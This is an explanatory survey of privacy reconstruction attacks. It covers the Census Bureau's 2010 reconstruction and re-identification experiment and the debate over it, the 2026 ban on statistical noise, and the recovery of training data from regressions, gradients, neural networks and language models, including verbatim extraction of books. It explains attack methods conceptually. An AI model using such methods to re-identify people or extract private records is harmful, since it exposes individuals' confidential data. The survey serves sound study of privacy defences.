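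Other blocks leave some doubt. Suppose a man in his early thirties and a woman in her late thirties are the only residents who reported more than one race. One table gives their ages, and another shows that one reported being white and Asian and the other white and Black. The tables don't show which person reported which combination, so two solutions fit.

To measure this uncertainty, Abowd and colleagues calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible when ages were grouped into bands. These blocks averaged about 22 residents, compared with about 114 in the rest. Nationwide, no solution could differ from the swapped file on more than 20.1% of records. An attacker can do the same calculation from public tables alone, and so learn which blocks have only one solution.

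### Linking the records to names

To re-identify someone, an attacker must attach a name to a reconstructed record. The Bureau used commercial databases from around 2010 that listed names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Its researchers looked for a person in the commercial data with the same block, sex and age as a reconstructed record, and gave that person the record's race and ethnicity. They then checked the result against the confidential census file.

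*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) reports that in the first results, 45% of reconstructed records had a match in the commercial data, and 38% of those matches were correct. The Bureau had therefore confirmed that it re-identified about 17% of the population, or 52 million people.

The full account raises the number of confirmed re-identifications to 68 million, out of 166 million attempted matches, so the attacker would be right about 41% of the time. Much of the error came from the commercial data, because only 37% of the usable commercial records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age band. When the researchers gave the attacker those facts from the census itself, confirmed re-identifications rose to 208.5 million, and 78% of attempts were correct. No real attacker would have such complete data, but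 an employer or a government agency might have data of similar quality on a smaller group.

### How much was chance

Ruggles and Van Riper objected that the Bureau had published its first results without comparing them with guesswork. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and filled them with people of random ages and sexes. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched somebody in the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8% of people, so the expected match rate on all the characteristics is 40.9%, only slightly below the Bureau's 46.48%.

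They also noticed that the exact match rate rose with block size. Reconstruction should work best in small blocks, where the tables leave fewer possibilities, whereas chance matches are more common in large ones.

Their simulation counts more random guesses as matches than the Bureau's test would. If a block has one man aged 44, every random guess of "male, 44" counts as a match in the simulation. Abowd and colleagues point out that in the Bureau's test, each real record could match only one reconstructed record.

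The exact match rate is also a poor test of what the tables reveal, because it depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of age within a band. For blocks with fewer than ten people, Ruggles and Van Riper's guesses matched on age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau had reported a match rate of just over 20% on all the characteristics. Ruggles and Van Riper replied that anyone guessing an exact age within a five-year band would be right about 20% of the time. But this explains the Bureau's rate only if the tables already give the person's sex, race and age band, which is most of what the Bureau was claiming.

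With age bands, the match rate stays between about 91% and 93% for all blocks with at least ten people and no longer rises with block size. In smaller blocks it is 74.0%, the same rate at which the swapped file matches the original. Almost all the errors in those blocks came from swapping, not from the reconstruction.

Ruggles and Van Riper's argument is stronger when applied to re-identification. Francis (2022) made a similar comparison in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, using a guess that everyone in a block belonged to its majority race. Abowd and colleagues found that this guess did about as well as the reconstruction over the whole population. With commercial data, the guess did better, confirming 76 million people compared with 68 million for the reconstruction. The total number of people confirmed is therefore a poor measure of how much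 the tables revealed.

The Bureau responded by asking whether the attacker could have drawn the same conclusion without the target's census form. Suppose a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident. An attacker who guesses that everyone is white is right about nine of the ten, and would make the same guess about any of those nine even if that person had never filled in the form. The guess is wrong about the Asian resident. If an attacker can learn that person's race from the tables, it is only because that person answered the census. Differential privacy relies on the same comparison between data with and without one person's record.

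Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block. The table shows the percentage of attempted identifications that were correct, both for everyone and for the subset of these people who lived in blocks with only one solution and were the only residents of their sex and age band.

| Source of race and ethnicity | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, census-quality data | Unlike neighbours, commercial data | Unlike neighbours, census-quality data |
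|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| The swapped file itself | 48.5% | 85.3% | 96.4% | 95.6% |

Guessing the most common race always fails for this group, because the group consists of people for whom that guess is wrong. Random guessing is a fairer comparison, and the reconstruction is right more than four times as often, a difference that guesswork can't explain.

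These results cover a fairly small part of the population, a group of 3.4 million people according to the paper's abstract. With census-quality data, the attack found a matching record for 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million. Swapping had removed the matching records for the remaining 1 million, so it protected more than a quarter of the group. With commercial data, the attack was correct for 560,000 people.

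The researchers also used the confidential answers to decide who belonged in the group. A real attacker would see only that a reconstructed record differed from the neighbours' records, and couldn't be certain that the person actually differed from the neighbours. So the 95% isn't exactly the attacker's chance of being right about such a record.

The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from an experiment with much heavier swapping. Ruggles and Van Riper cited an early Bureau test in which swapping half of all households lowered the exact match rate only from 44.6% to 42.7%, and concluded that most matches must be due to chance. In the full account, a 50% swap rate had a much larger effect. The exact match rate was 32.7%, and the rate for age bands was 62.6%. This is hard to reconcile with the reconstruction being mostly luck. Even with that much swapping, the attack was right about more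 than three quarters of its attempted identifications in the narrower group.

### Many solutions, and records without names

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. The Bureau had tested only one of these reconstructions. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer added that Dinur and Nissim's theorem limits how far a reconstruction can be from the truth, and that the Bureau had given no such limit.

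That was a fair criticism of the first results, but the later calculations supply the limit, at least relative to the swapped file. If 40 blocks have two solutions each, there are about a trillion combinations. As in the 2003 attack, though, the number matters little if the solutions are all much alike. For the 97 million people in blocks with one solution, the objection applies only to their exact ages. For everyone else it still partly holds, because the solver's first answer may give a person the wrong race.

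Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer's other main objection is that reconstruction isn't re-identification. They imagine a block with ten residents, all white, non-Hispanic men aged 44. The tables reveal all ten records perfectly, and an attacker with a list of names can give each man the correct race. But if each record also gave a different relationship to the head of the household, the attacker would have only a one in ten chance of matching a particular man to his record.

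A block of similar people is easy to reconstruct, but its residents are hard to re-identify, and the Bureau's overall count includes many people in such blocks. An attacker who only wants to know one man's race could learn it from his nine neighbours without finding his record, which isn't a breach of his confidentiality by the Bureau's own standard.

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer accept that a person can be unequivocally re-identified when a published count is 1. About 44% of people in the 2010 census were the only residents of their block with their sex and age. Everyone in the narrower group in the Bureau's results was unique in this way, so the objection largely fails for that group. It is still a good reason not to quote 52 million or 208.5 million as the number of people whose privacy the tables violated.

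Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argue that the Bureau made reconstruction easy by publishing exact totals for every block, and that this mattered more than its choice of swapping. Blocks with only one resident support this argument. In one South Dakota block, three tables are enough to show that the only resident was a white, non-Hispanic man in his late twenties.

### Ranking the reconstructed records

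An attacker can be confident about some records even when several solutions fit the published statistics. In Garfinkel and colleagues' block, the four Black residents appeared in all eight solutions. Dick, Dwork and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022). Their program starts from random records and adjusts them until the resulting statistics are close to the published ones. They ran it 100 times with different random choices, then ranked the records by how often each one appeared.

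They tested it on one census tract from each of the 50 states and on 300 blocks, using the kinds of tables the Bureau had attacked. Because the real records are secret, they used artificial ones the Bureau had designed to resemble the 2010 census. They counted a reconstructed record as correct if the data contained an identical record.

For the tracts, when the attack didn't have to identify the block a person lived in, more than 90% of the top-ranked records were correct until the list reached about half the number of distinct records in the tract. Accuracy fell beyond that point.

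To address the objection about chance, they compared the attack with guesses based on the population of the country, the state and the county. The attack did better than all of these. It did worse only than an unrealistically well-informed guesser, who used the actual records of a random half of the tract's residents to guess the other half. When the attack started from that same half instead of from random records, it did better than this guesser too. So the published statistics revealed more about these particular residents than their neighbours' records did.

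The method did even better on data from the American Community Survey, which has more questions. Using every table that combined two or three characteristics, it beat the well-informed guesser without any head start, and more than 80% of even its lowest-ranked records were correct.

The artificial census data had some odd features, such as an unusual number of records that appeared exactly five times, so Dick and colleagues put more weight on the comparisons than on the percentages. An attacker could use their ranking to decide which records to investigate first, but not to estimate how likely any given record is to be correct. The attacker would need another source to check the records.

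An investigator who can rank the records by reliability, or pick out the blocks with only one solution, has no reason to start with the unreliable ones. This partly answers a further objection from Ruggles, that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data were wrong.

### Reconstruction, re-identification and harm

*Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) treats reconstructing records and matching them to people as two steps, each with its own success rate. The evidence for reconstruction is strong, since anyone can check from public tables that a block has only one solution. Matching depends on the attacker's other data and on how unusual the target is. The Bureau's results establish matches for hundreds of thousands of people with the commercial data of 2010 and for a few million with better data,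 but neither step shows that anyone has been harmed.

*It’s None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, found no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. This is some evidence that the risk was low, but an attacker would have little reason to publicise a success, and the victim might never find out. Ruggles and Van Riper add that the census asks few sensitive questions, and that much of the information it collects is available from voter registration or property records.

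Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race and ethnicity only as an example. Census tables also include household information that might reveal that a couple is of the same sex, that a child is adopted or that more people live in a flat than the lease allows. Revealing such facts is a more plausible harm, but the Bureau didn't try to reconstruct households, so its experiment doesn't show how often an attempt to learn these facts would succeed.

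Dick and colleagues mention two cases in which the US government used census data to target or monitor minorities. During the Second World War, officials used the data to find Japanese Americans for internment, and in 2002 the Department of Homeland Security obtained special tables on Arab Americans. Neither case required a reconstruction attack, but both show that information about where a minority lives can be dangerous even when each person's race seems to be no secret.

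US law forbids the Bureau to publish anything from which the data a particular person supplied "can be identified", even without proof of harm. The 2010 tables came close to allowing this for people unlike their neighbours, so the Bureau would have had reason to change its methods even if no outsider had ever tried the attack.

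## Statistical noise in the US census, from adoption in 2020 to the ban of 2026

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy. In June 2026 its parent agency, the US Department of Commerce, banned noise from all the Bureau's new statistics. The Bureau can now protect them only by rounding, grouping or withholding figures, and Dinur and Nissim's theorem helps show how much protection each method can give.

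### How the 2020 system worked

The Bureau counted people of each type at six levels, from the nation down through states, counties, tracts and block groups to single blocks. It added random whole numbers, drawn from a distribution much like a bell curve, to these counts. Some of the noisy counts were negative, and the counts for a tract's blocks no longer added up to the count for the tract. To fix this, the Bureau worked down from the national figures, looking at each level for non-negative whole numbers that were close to the noisy counts and added up to the figures for the level above.

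The Census Bureau added no noise to the state populations that decide how many seats each state gets in Congress. Publishing exact totals violates the strict definition of differential privacy, because moving one person from Ohio to Iowa is certain to change them. *A refreshment stirred, not shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) therefore analyses the system as a form of differential privacy that leaves certain totals unaltered.

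The Bureau's first public test, in 2019, used ε = 4 for data about people. Users complained that the results were too inaccurate, and the Bureau raised the budget. The redistricting data it published in August 2021, which states use to redraw voting districts, had an ε of 17.14 for people and a δ of one in ten billion. The formal guarantee was weak, since that ε alone would let an attacker's odds change by a factor of about 28 million. The actual protection was probably much better, because the budget covered all the redistricting tables about people at all six levels.

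Many of the complaints about small areas concerned the adjustment as well as the noise. Suppose a tract has 100 blocks, and all 300 members of some minority live in one of them. The Bureau adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each block's count of that minority, and the tract's total is exactly right. About half of the 99 blocks with no members get a positive count. The negative counts have to rise to zero, which makes the total too high, so the least-squares adjustment lowers all the positive counts. On average, the block with 300 members loses about nine of them to blocks where none live. The Bureau also added noise to the counts of adults and children separately, so the published tables show some blocks with children and no adults.

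Republican officials in Alabama sued to stop the new system. According to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), that case was eventually dropped, and states across the country drew their maps from the noisy data. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* also describes good-faith criticism from experts who feared the method would distort the data.

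### The order of June 2026

Department Administrative Order 216-26 took effect on 4 June 2026 and covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) defines three kinds of protection:

- **Noise infusion** means changing a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries".
- **Coarsening** means publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges.
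- **Suppression** means redacting certain values.

The order bans noise infusion for every statistical product and makes coarsening the preferred method. The two agencies may use suppression only where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability. The order doesn't change confidentiality law, and it requires them to evaluate the laws that apply to each product before publishing it.

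The definition of noise is short, and the Bureau had to decide what it covered. In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* classified both record swapping and synthetic data as banned. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, explained at a statistics conference that swapping changes the values in protected records (Hart 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). The ban therefore covers swapping, the method used in the censuses from 1990 to 2010, as well as the method used in 2020.

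*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports from the same session that the Bureau will still allow two random methods, subsampling and probabilistic rounding, because they leave the underlying records intact. Hart adds that probabilistic rounding needs approval for each product and isn't available for the 2030 census.

| Method | Status for new official statistics |
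|---|---|
| Differential privacy and other random noise | Banned |
| Swapping | Banned |
| Synthetic data as the published product | Banned |
| Rounding, grouping and ranges | Preferred |
| Random subsampling | Allowed |
| Probabilistic rounding | Allowed with approval, except for the 2030 census |
| Suppression | Last resort |

This line is hard to justify mathematically. Adding noise to a finished count also leaves the records intact, and probabilistic rounding is a kind of noise. It turns a count of 43 into 40 with probability 70% and into 50 with probability 30%, so the result is right on average. But it lacks the privacy guarantee of well-chosen noise. A count of 40 always stays at 40, while a count of 41 becomes 50 one time in ten. An attacker who knows that exactly 40 people in a group besides Mr X have some property, and sees a published count of 50, can be certain that Mr X has it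 too.

The order also has exceptions. Bureau staff may still use noise in working papers and journal articles if they state that the views are their own. About a dozen states supply employment records under agreements that require noise, and the products built on those records will keep it until the agreements change.

### The arguments for and against

The Department defends the ban on grounds of accuracy and public trust. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the Department's statistics, but she didn't respond when asked for examples. The Bureau called the order a positive shift that would put accuracy first. Its officials also argued that noise is hard to explain, whereas users can see rounding and blanks and allow for them.

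This criticism has some merit. A count rounded to the nearest 10 is always within 5 of the truth, and a block of children without adults does look like a mistake. But the objection to hidden changes applies more to swapping than to differential privacy. The Bureau kept its swapping rate secret, while it published the distribution of its 2020 noise and later released the noisy counts from before the adjustment.

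Hart makes a different argument for the order. Hart argues that choosing ε means deciding how much risk to accept, which is a job for accountable officials, although Bureau staff had long presented it as a technical matter. Several audience members at the conference replied that the order also restricts the methods themselves, which they thought should be left to the agencies' experts.

Cynthia Dwork and her co-signers predict in *An American privacy emergency* (2026) that the ban will lead to less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection or both. The Association of Public Data Users makes the same prediction in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Dwork et al. accept that coarsening and suppression work well enough for most national figures, but argue that agencies turned to noise because these older methods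 failed for fine detail about places and industries. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning noise doesn't remove the trade-off between detail and privacy.

The best figure for the possible loss of detail is for business data. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), only 10% of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which describe jobs and hiring by area and industry, could be released without noise in a Bureau simulation. These indicators are among the products that keep their noise for now because of the agreements with states.

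The closest precedent for the census itself is 1980, when the Bureau last published redistricting data without noise. That file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block-level figures only for some areas. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the adoption of differential privacy, expects most mapmakers to find the 2030 data unusable if coarsening is the only protection. He is defending his own system, but the Bureau also says that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups.

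Critics also dispute the motive. Dwork et al. write that "the acting force behind this order is political interest, not scientific merit". They cite the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, which had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship even if the census asked about it. Jarosz and colleagues say that leaked plans for the 2030 census use the order as a pretext for dropping questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Bureau officials gave public trust as the reason and said that the budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise. The complaint about citizenship is evidence of what one group of supporters wanted, but it doesn't establish why the Department acted.

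### Rounding and suppression under the theorem

The 2003 theorem applies to rounding as it does to any other error. Rounding to the nearest 10 gives an error bound E of 5, far below the square-root threshold of 100 for 10,000 patients. If a hospital published rounded counts for the 16,384 groups in Dwork and Yekhanin's Fourier attack, an attacker would get at most 36 × 5², or 900, of the 10,000 secret bits wrong. Rounding to the nearest 100 would remove the guarantee, since the bound on wrong bits would rise to 90,000, more than the number of patients.

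Rounding isn't clearly more accurate than noise either. When a count is equally likely to end in any digit, rounding it to the nearest 10 produces an error with a standard deviation of about 2.9. Laplace noise for one counting query at ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 2.8. The rounding error never exceeds 5, while the noise exceeds 5 about 8% of the time. But the noise limits what anyone can learn about Mr X, and ordinary rounding doesn't. If 44 other people in his group have some property, the published count is 40 without him and 50 with him, so an attacker who knows about the others learns for certain whether he has it too.

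Grouping works differently from rounding, although the order puts both under the same heading. An agency that merges two age bands publishes fewer counts, but each is still exact (E = 0). Whether this protects anyone depends on which other totals the agency publishes.

Dwork et al. illustrate this with a county that has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Suppose the agency never publishes a figure for a single firm, only these totals of employees:

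| Total | Exact | Rounded to the nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both breweries | 68 | 70 |
| Both South Bend firms | 38 | 40 |
| Both publicly owned firms | 54 | 50 |

Adding the first and third totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the second total and halving the result gives (68 + 54 − 38)/2 = 42, the exact number of workers at the North Bend brewery. With the rounded totals, the same calculation gives 40, and the attacker knows the true figure is between 33 and 47. Rounding hides the exact number, but that range might be enough for a competitor. If the agency left out any one of the three totals, this calculation would be impossible.

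Publishing less is therefore the main protection the order leaves. The Bureau's simulated attack on the 2010 census used roughly 16 independent statistics per person. With far fewer than one per person, an attacker couldn't reconstruct a whole database of coin-flip bits, even if the statistics were exact. Suppression has a similar effect, since each blank cell leaves an attacker with one fewer inequality. But suppressing one cell often requires suppressing others, and the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) warns of cascading gaps.

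None of this proves that attackers could reconstruct individual records from the rounded census tables of 2030. The Bureau doesn't choose its groups at random, and many of its tables are histograms, which aren't enough for reconstruction by themselves. The 2010 tables overlapped enough to make reconstruction possible in most blocks, but that finding is specific to those tables and doesn't follow from the theorem.

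The theorem is also about large databases, and a typical census block is tiny. In a block of 22 people, almost every combination of sex, age and race has fewer than five members, so rounding to the nearest 10 would turn nearly every count into zero. That table would protect the residents well because it would reveal little about them. For a tract of several thousand people, rounding would leave many more useful counts, and many overlapping tables could reveal a good deal.

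With differential privacy, the Bureau could add up the privacy losses from separate releases by a known rule. Coarsening has no such rule, and two tables that are each safe can be unsafe together. For example, if one table counts residents under 20 and another counts those under 21, the difference is the number who are exactly 20. The Bureau therefore has to test each proposed set of tables by attacking it. Its officials say that the law still forbids statistics that allow re-identification through reconstruction, and that they will assess the risk case by case. According to Hart, they had yet to say what method will replace formal privacy accounting.

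### Effects by December 2026

The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey of the population. The Census Bureau (2026) said on 4 August that it was still looking for ways to publish the survey's one-year tables while complying with the order. The Census Project (2026) blamed the order for the delay in a letter whose signers included the American Statistical Association.

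The tables came out on 29 October, about six weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with small counts with those from the previous four years, and found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had cut back on data. That is reassuring for users, but the test was easy because the main one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, and the supplementary ones places with at least 20,000, where confidentiality is easiest to protect. The comparison also can't show whether the new tables protect people as well as the old ones did.

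The five-year tables will be a harder test because they cover much smaller places. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing them in January 2027. They will show only part of the effect, because four of their five years of data predate the order. The first five-year tables without newly added noise will be those for 2029.

The order has forced the Census Bureau to change its plans for the 2030 census. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* lists ten methods that staff had considered for protecting block populations, and the order rules out at least five of them, including three kinds of swapping. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and, according to Hart, to use public comments when making decisions in 2028. Jarosz and colleagues report that the release will include a simulated version of the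 unprotected census file, so outside researchers will be able to attack the proposed tables and check their results. A new president could revoke the order before the census.

Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration proposed leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the 2030 count and dropping the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Without a question on race, the census tables couldn't reveal anyone's race, but mapmakers also couldn't use them to check whether a district treats minority voters fairly.

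Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the agencies what technical evidence supported the order and whether they consulted experts, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) discusses Republican legislation on a citizenship question. America First Legal, co-founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force new 2020 results without differential privacy. A three-judge court ruled that it had sued too late. The group filed again, and as of June 2026 that case was continuing against a different statistical technique.

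## Reconstructing training data from trained models

A hospital that publishes no tables may still release a model trained on its patients' records. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit those records, so an attacker might work backwards from the parameters to the records. For a simple regression, this is much like reconstruction from published counts. A neural network is much less like a set of query answers, and most attacks on neural networks grew out of work other than Dinur and Nissim's.

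### Regression coefficients as query answers

Suppose five patients are aged 31, 44, 52, 63 and 70, and the two aged 52 and 70 have a disease. A researcher records illness as 1 and health as 0, fits a straight line by least squares and publishes it:

predicted illness = −0.585 + 0.0189 × age.

Apart from rounding, a least-squares line satisfies two equations. Its predictions for the five patients add up to the number who are ill, and the predictions multiplied by each patient's age add up to the total age of the ill patients. An attacker who knows the five ages can calculate both sums. The first is 1.989, so two patients are ill. The second is 121.4, and the closest pair of ages is 52 and 70, which add up to 122. The next closest pair adds up to 115.

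Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, showed that this works for a large class of published models. Let U be the table of attributes the attacker knows, with one row per patient, s the list of secret bits and θ the published coefficients. Least squares guarantees that

Uᵀs = UᵀUθ.

The attacker can compute the right-hand side. Each entry on the left is a weighted sum of the secret bits, so each coefficient gives one linear equation. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, gives equations of the same kind, with the model's predicted probabilities on the right.

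The method also covers some statistics that don't look like sums of secret bits. Because a bit is either 0 or 1, any quantity that depends on it equals a constant plus a multiple of the bit. Suppose a hospital reports that a decision tree misdiagnoses 8% of its patients. The attacker can work out the tree's prediction for each patient. The number of errors is the number of ill patients predicted healthy plus the number of healthy patients predicted ill, so the reported error rate gives the attacker one more linear equation in the secret bits.

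Kasiviswanathan and colleagues studied a hospital that holds a secret bit for each of n patients, recording whether the patient has a disease. The hospital publishes a separate regression of the disease on each of at least 2n independent random attributes. They proved that an attacker can recover nearly all the secret bits if the error in each coefficient is well below 1/√n. This corresponds to the √n threshold for sums, because converting a coefficient back into a sum over patients multiplies its error by a number on the order of n.

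For 10,000 patients, the attack requires errors well below 0.01 and an attacker who knows 20,000 attributes of every patient. Genetic studies publish results for that many variants, but few other studies do. A regression on ten attributes gives only about ten equations, far too few to determine 10,000 bits.

### How a neural network differs

A neural network passes its input through several layers, each of which computes weighted sums and then applies a simple nonlinear function. If the attacker wants to recover whole images or records, the equations that connect them to the network's weights are nonlinear, so a linear program can't solve them. The attacker also can't choose the questions, since the training method determines what the weights reveal. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* notes that machine learning has no formal theory of reconstruction like Dinur and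 Nissim's, although researchers have proved some bounds on the risk.

The 2003 attack needs many answers. A developer may release only one model, but that model can contain millions of numbers, and each may give the attacker an equation.

### Gradients shared during training

Some training methods release something much closer to a set of query answers. In *federated learning*, several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital calculates a *gradient* from its own records and sends it to a central server. The gradient measures how much the model's total error on those records would change if each parameter changed slightly. The total error is a sum over patients, so the gradient is too.

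In logistic regression, each patient's contribution to the gradient is the model's prediction error for the constant term, and that error multiplied by the matching attribute for every other term. Suppose a hospital computes a gradient from one patient, who is 70 and has a blood pressure of 150. The model gives her a 20% chance of being ill, and she is ill, so the error is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and the hospital sends −0.8, −56 and −120. Anyone who sees these numbers can divide the last two by the first to get 70 and 150, and can tell from the minus sign that she is ill.

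With a batch of 50 patients, the server receives only the sum of their gradients. If it knows the patients' attributes but not their diagnoses, every entry in the gradient is a linear equation in 50 secret bits, one for each diagnosis. This is true even for a neural network, because the bits are the only unknowns and each can take just two values.

If the attributes are secret as well, the equations are no longer linear. The attacker can then use *gradient inversion*, which means starting with invented records and adjusting them until their gradient matches the one the hospital sent. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, point out that this is easier than attacking a finished model, because each gradient depends on only a small batch of records.

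The attack needs access to the gradients, so it doesn't threaten a developer who trains a model in one place and releases only the trained model. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* also cites a review that found some defences, such as rounding the gradients or deleting parts of them, can work with only a slight loss of accuracy.

### An attacker who knows all but one record

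Balle and colleagues studied reconstruction from fully trained models. Their attacker knows the model's parameters, how the developer trained it and, as in Dinur and Nissim's 2003 privacy game, every record except one.

For many regression models, the attacker can calculate the missing record exactly. At the end of training, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so the missing record's gradient is minus the sum of the others.

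In the example with five patients, suppose the attacker knows everything about the four youngest and nothing about the fifth. With the unrounded line, the prediction errors for those four add up to 0.259. When each error is multiplied by that patient's age, they add up to 18.13. Dividing 18.13 by 0.259 gives 70, the missing patient's age. The line predicts 0.741 at that age, and the missing error must be −0.259, so the patient's true value is 1. The method works equally well whether or not the model *overfits*, that is, fits its training records much better than new ones.

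Because neural networks don't allow such a direct calculation, Balle and colleagues' attacker trains thousands of copies of the model, each on the known records plus a different extra image. The attacker then trains a separate network to work out the extra image from a copy's weights, and uses that network on the real model's weights to reconstruct the unknown image.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 small colour photographs, each hidden in the training data of a separate model. They compared each reconstruction with whichever image the attacker already had that was most similar to the hidden one, since an attacker who can't get closer than that has learned little from the model.

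| Average squared error per pixel | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstruction | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Reconstruction, starting weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack needed about 8,000 copies of the model to beat the comparison on digits and 10,000 on photographs. It failed when the attacker didn't know the random weights training started from. Developers often keep these weights secret, but those who adapt a public model start from weights anyone can download.

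The photograph classifiers were only about 40% accurate, partly because the researchers trained them on a tenth of the usual data. But the attack also succeeded on models that were about 50% accurate when the attacker knew 50,000 other training images.

### Equations that a trained network satisfies

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, attacked networks without knowing any of the training records. They relied on a theorem about networks that sort inputs into two classes. Under certain conditions, long training brings the weights θ close to satisfying

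θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ),

up to an overall scale. Here xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its class, +1 or −1. Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the network's output for that image, and ∇ measures how the output changes with each weight. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and they are zero for all images except those closest to the boundary between the classes. The attacker knows θ and searches for images and multipliers that make the two sides match.

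Each weight gives one equation. A network trained to sort 500 photographs into animals and vehicles had about 4.1 million weights, while the photographs contained about 1.5 million pixel values. Having more equations than unknowns may provide enough information to recover the images, but doesn't guarantee it because the equations are nonlinear. Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of images that were noisy but clearly recognisable. The network also worked on new photographs, classifying 77.6% of them correctly.

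A real attacker would have trouble using the results. The search produced 100,000 candidate images for each network, and the researchers picked out the good ones by comparing them with the true training set. They also trained the networks for a million passes through the data. Reconstruction became harder with more training images, and *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that later versions of the attack still work on at most a few thousand examples and mostly on simple networks.

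In the 2003 attack, the disqualifying lemma ensures that no database very different from the true one fits all the answers. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that Haim and colleagues' equations don't ensure this for training images. If two training images have the same class and activate the same units in the network, a suitable blend of the two can replace them both and still satisfy the equations. Two images on opposite sides of a single training image can also replace it. For a two-layer network, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones if the training data don't span every dimension of the space, and 500 photographs can't span 3,072 dimensions.

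Many of these alternatives aren't valid images, because their pixel values are too large or too small. Haim and colleagues' attack penalised such values, which may be why it worked. When Refael and colleagues gave the attacker a vaguer idea of the valid range, the reconstructions moved further from the real images.

Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues concluded that more thoroughly trained networks are harder to attack. The second result concerns attackers who know little about the data, so both findings could be right in their own settings.

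### Memorised text

A language model produces text, so an attacker can sometimes get training data just by prompting it. Researchers call this *extraction*. Unlike reconstruction from statistics, it doesn't require combining many answers, because the model outputs the passage whole.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with the first demonstration, in 2021, that training data can be extracted from large language models. They generated many samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for text to which the model assigned a high probability even though it wasn't simple or repetitive. They then checked whether these passages were in the training data. Some of those they found had appeared there only a few times.

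The standard test now uses 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a known training text. The tester gives the model the first 50 and counts the passage as extracted if the model continues with exactly the next 50. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, and models are more likely to memorise sequences that are repeated in the training data. A model that fails the test may still have memorised the passage, since another prompt might produce it.

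Averages like these hide large differences between texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public. Most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could reproduce almost the whole book.

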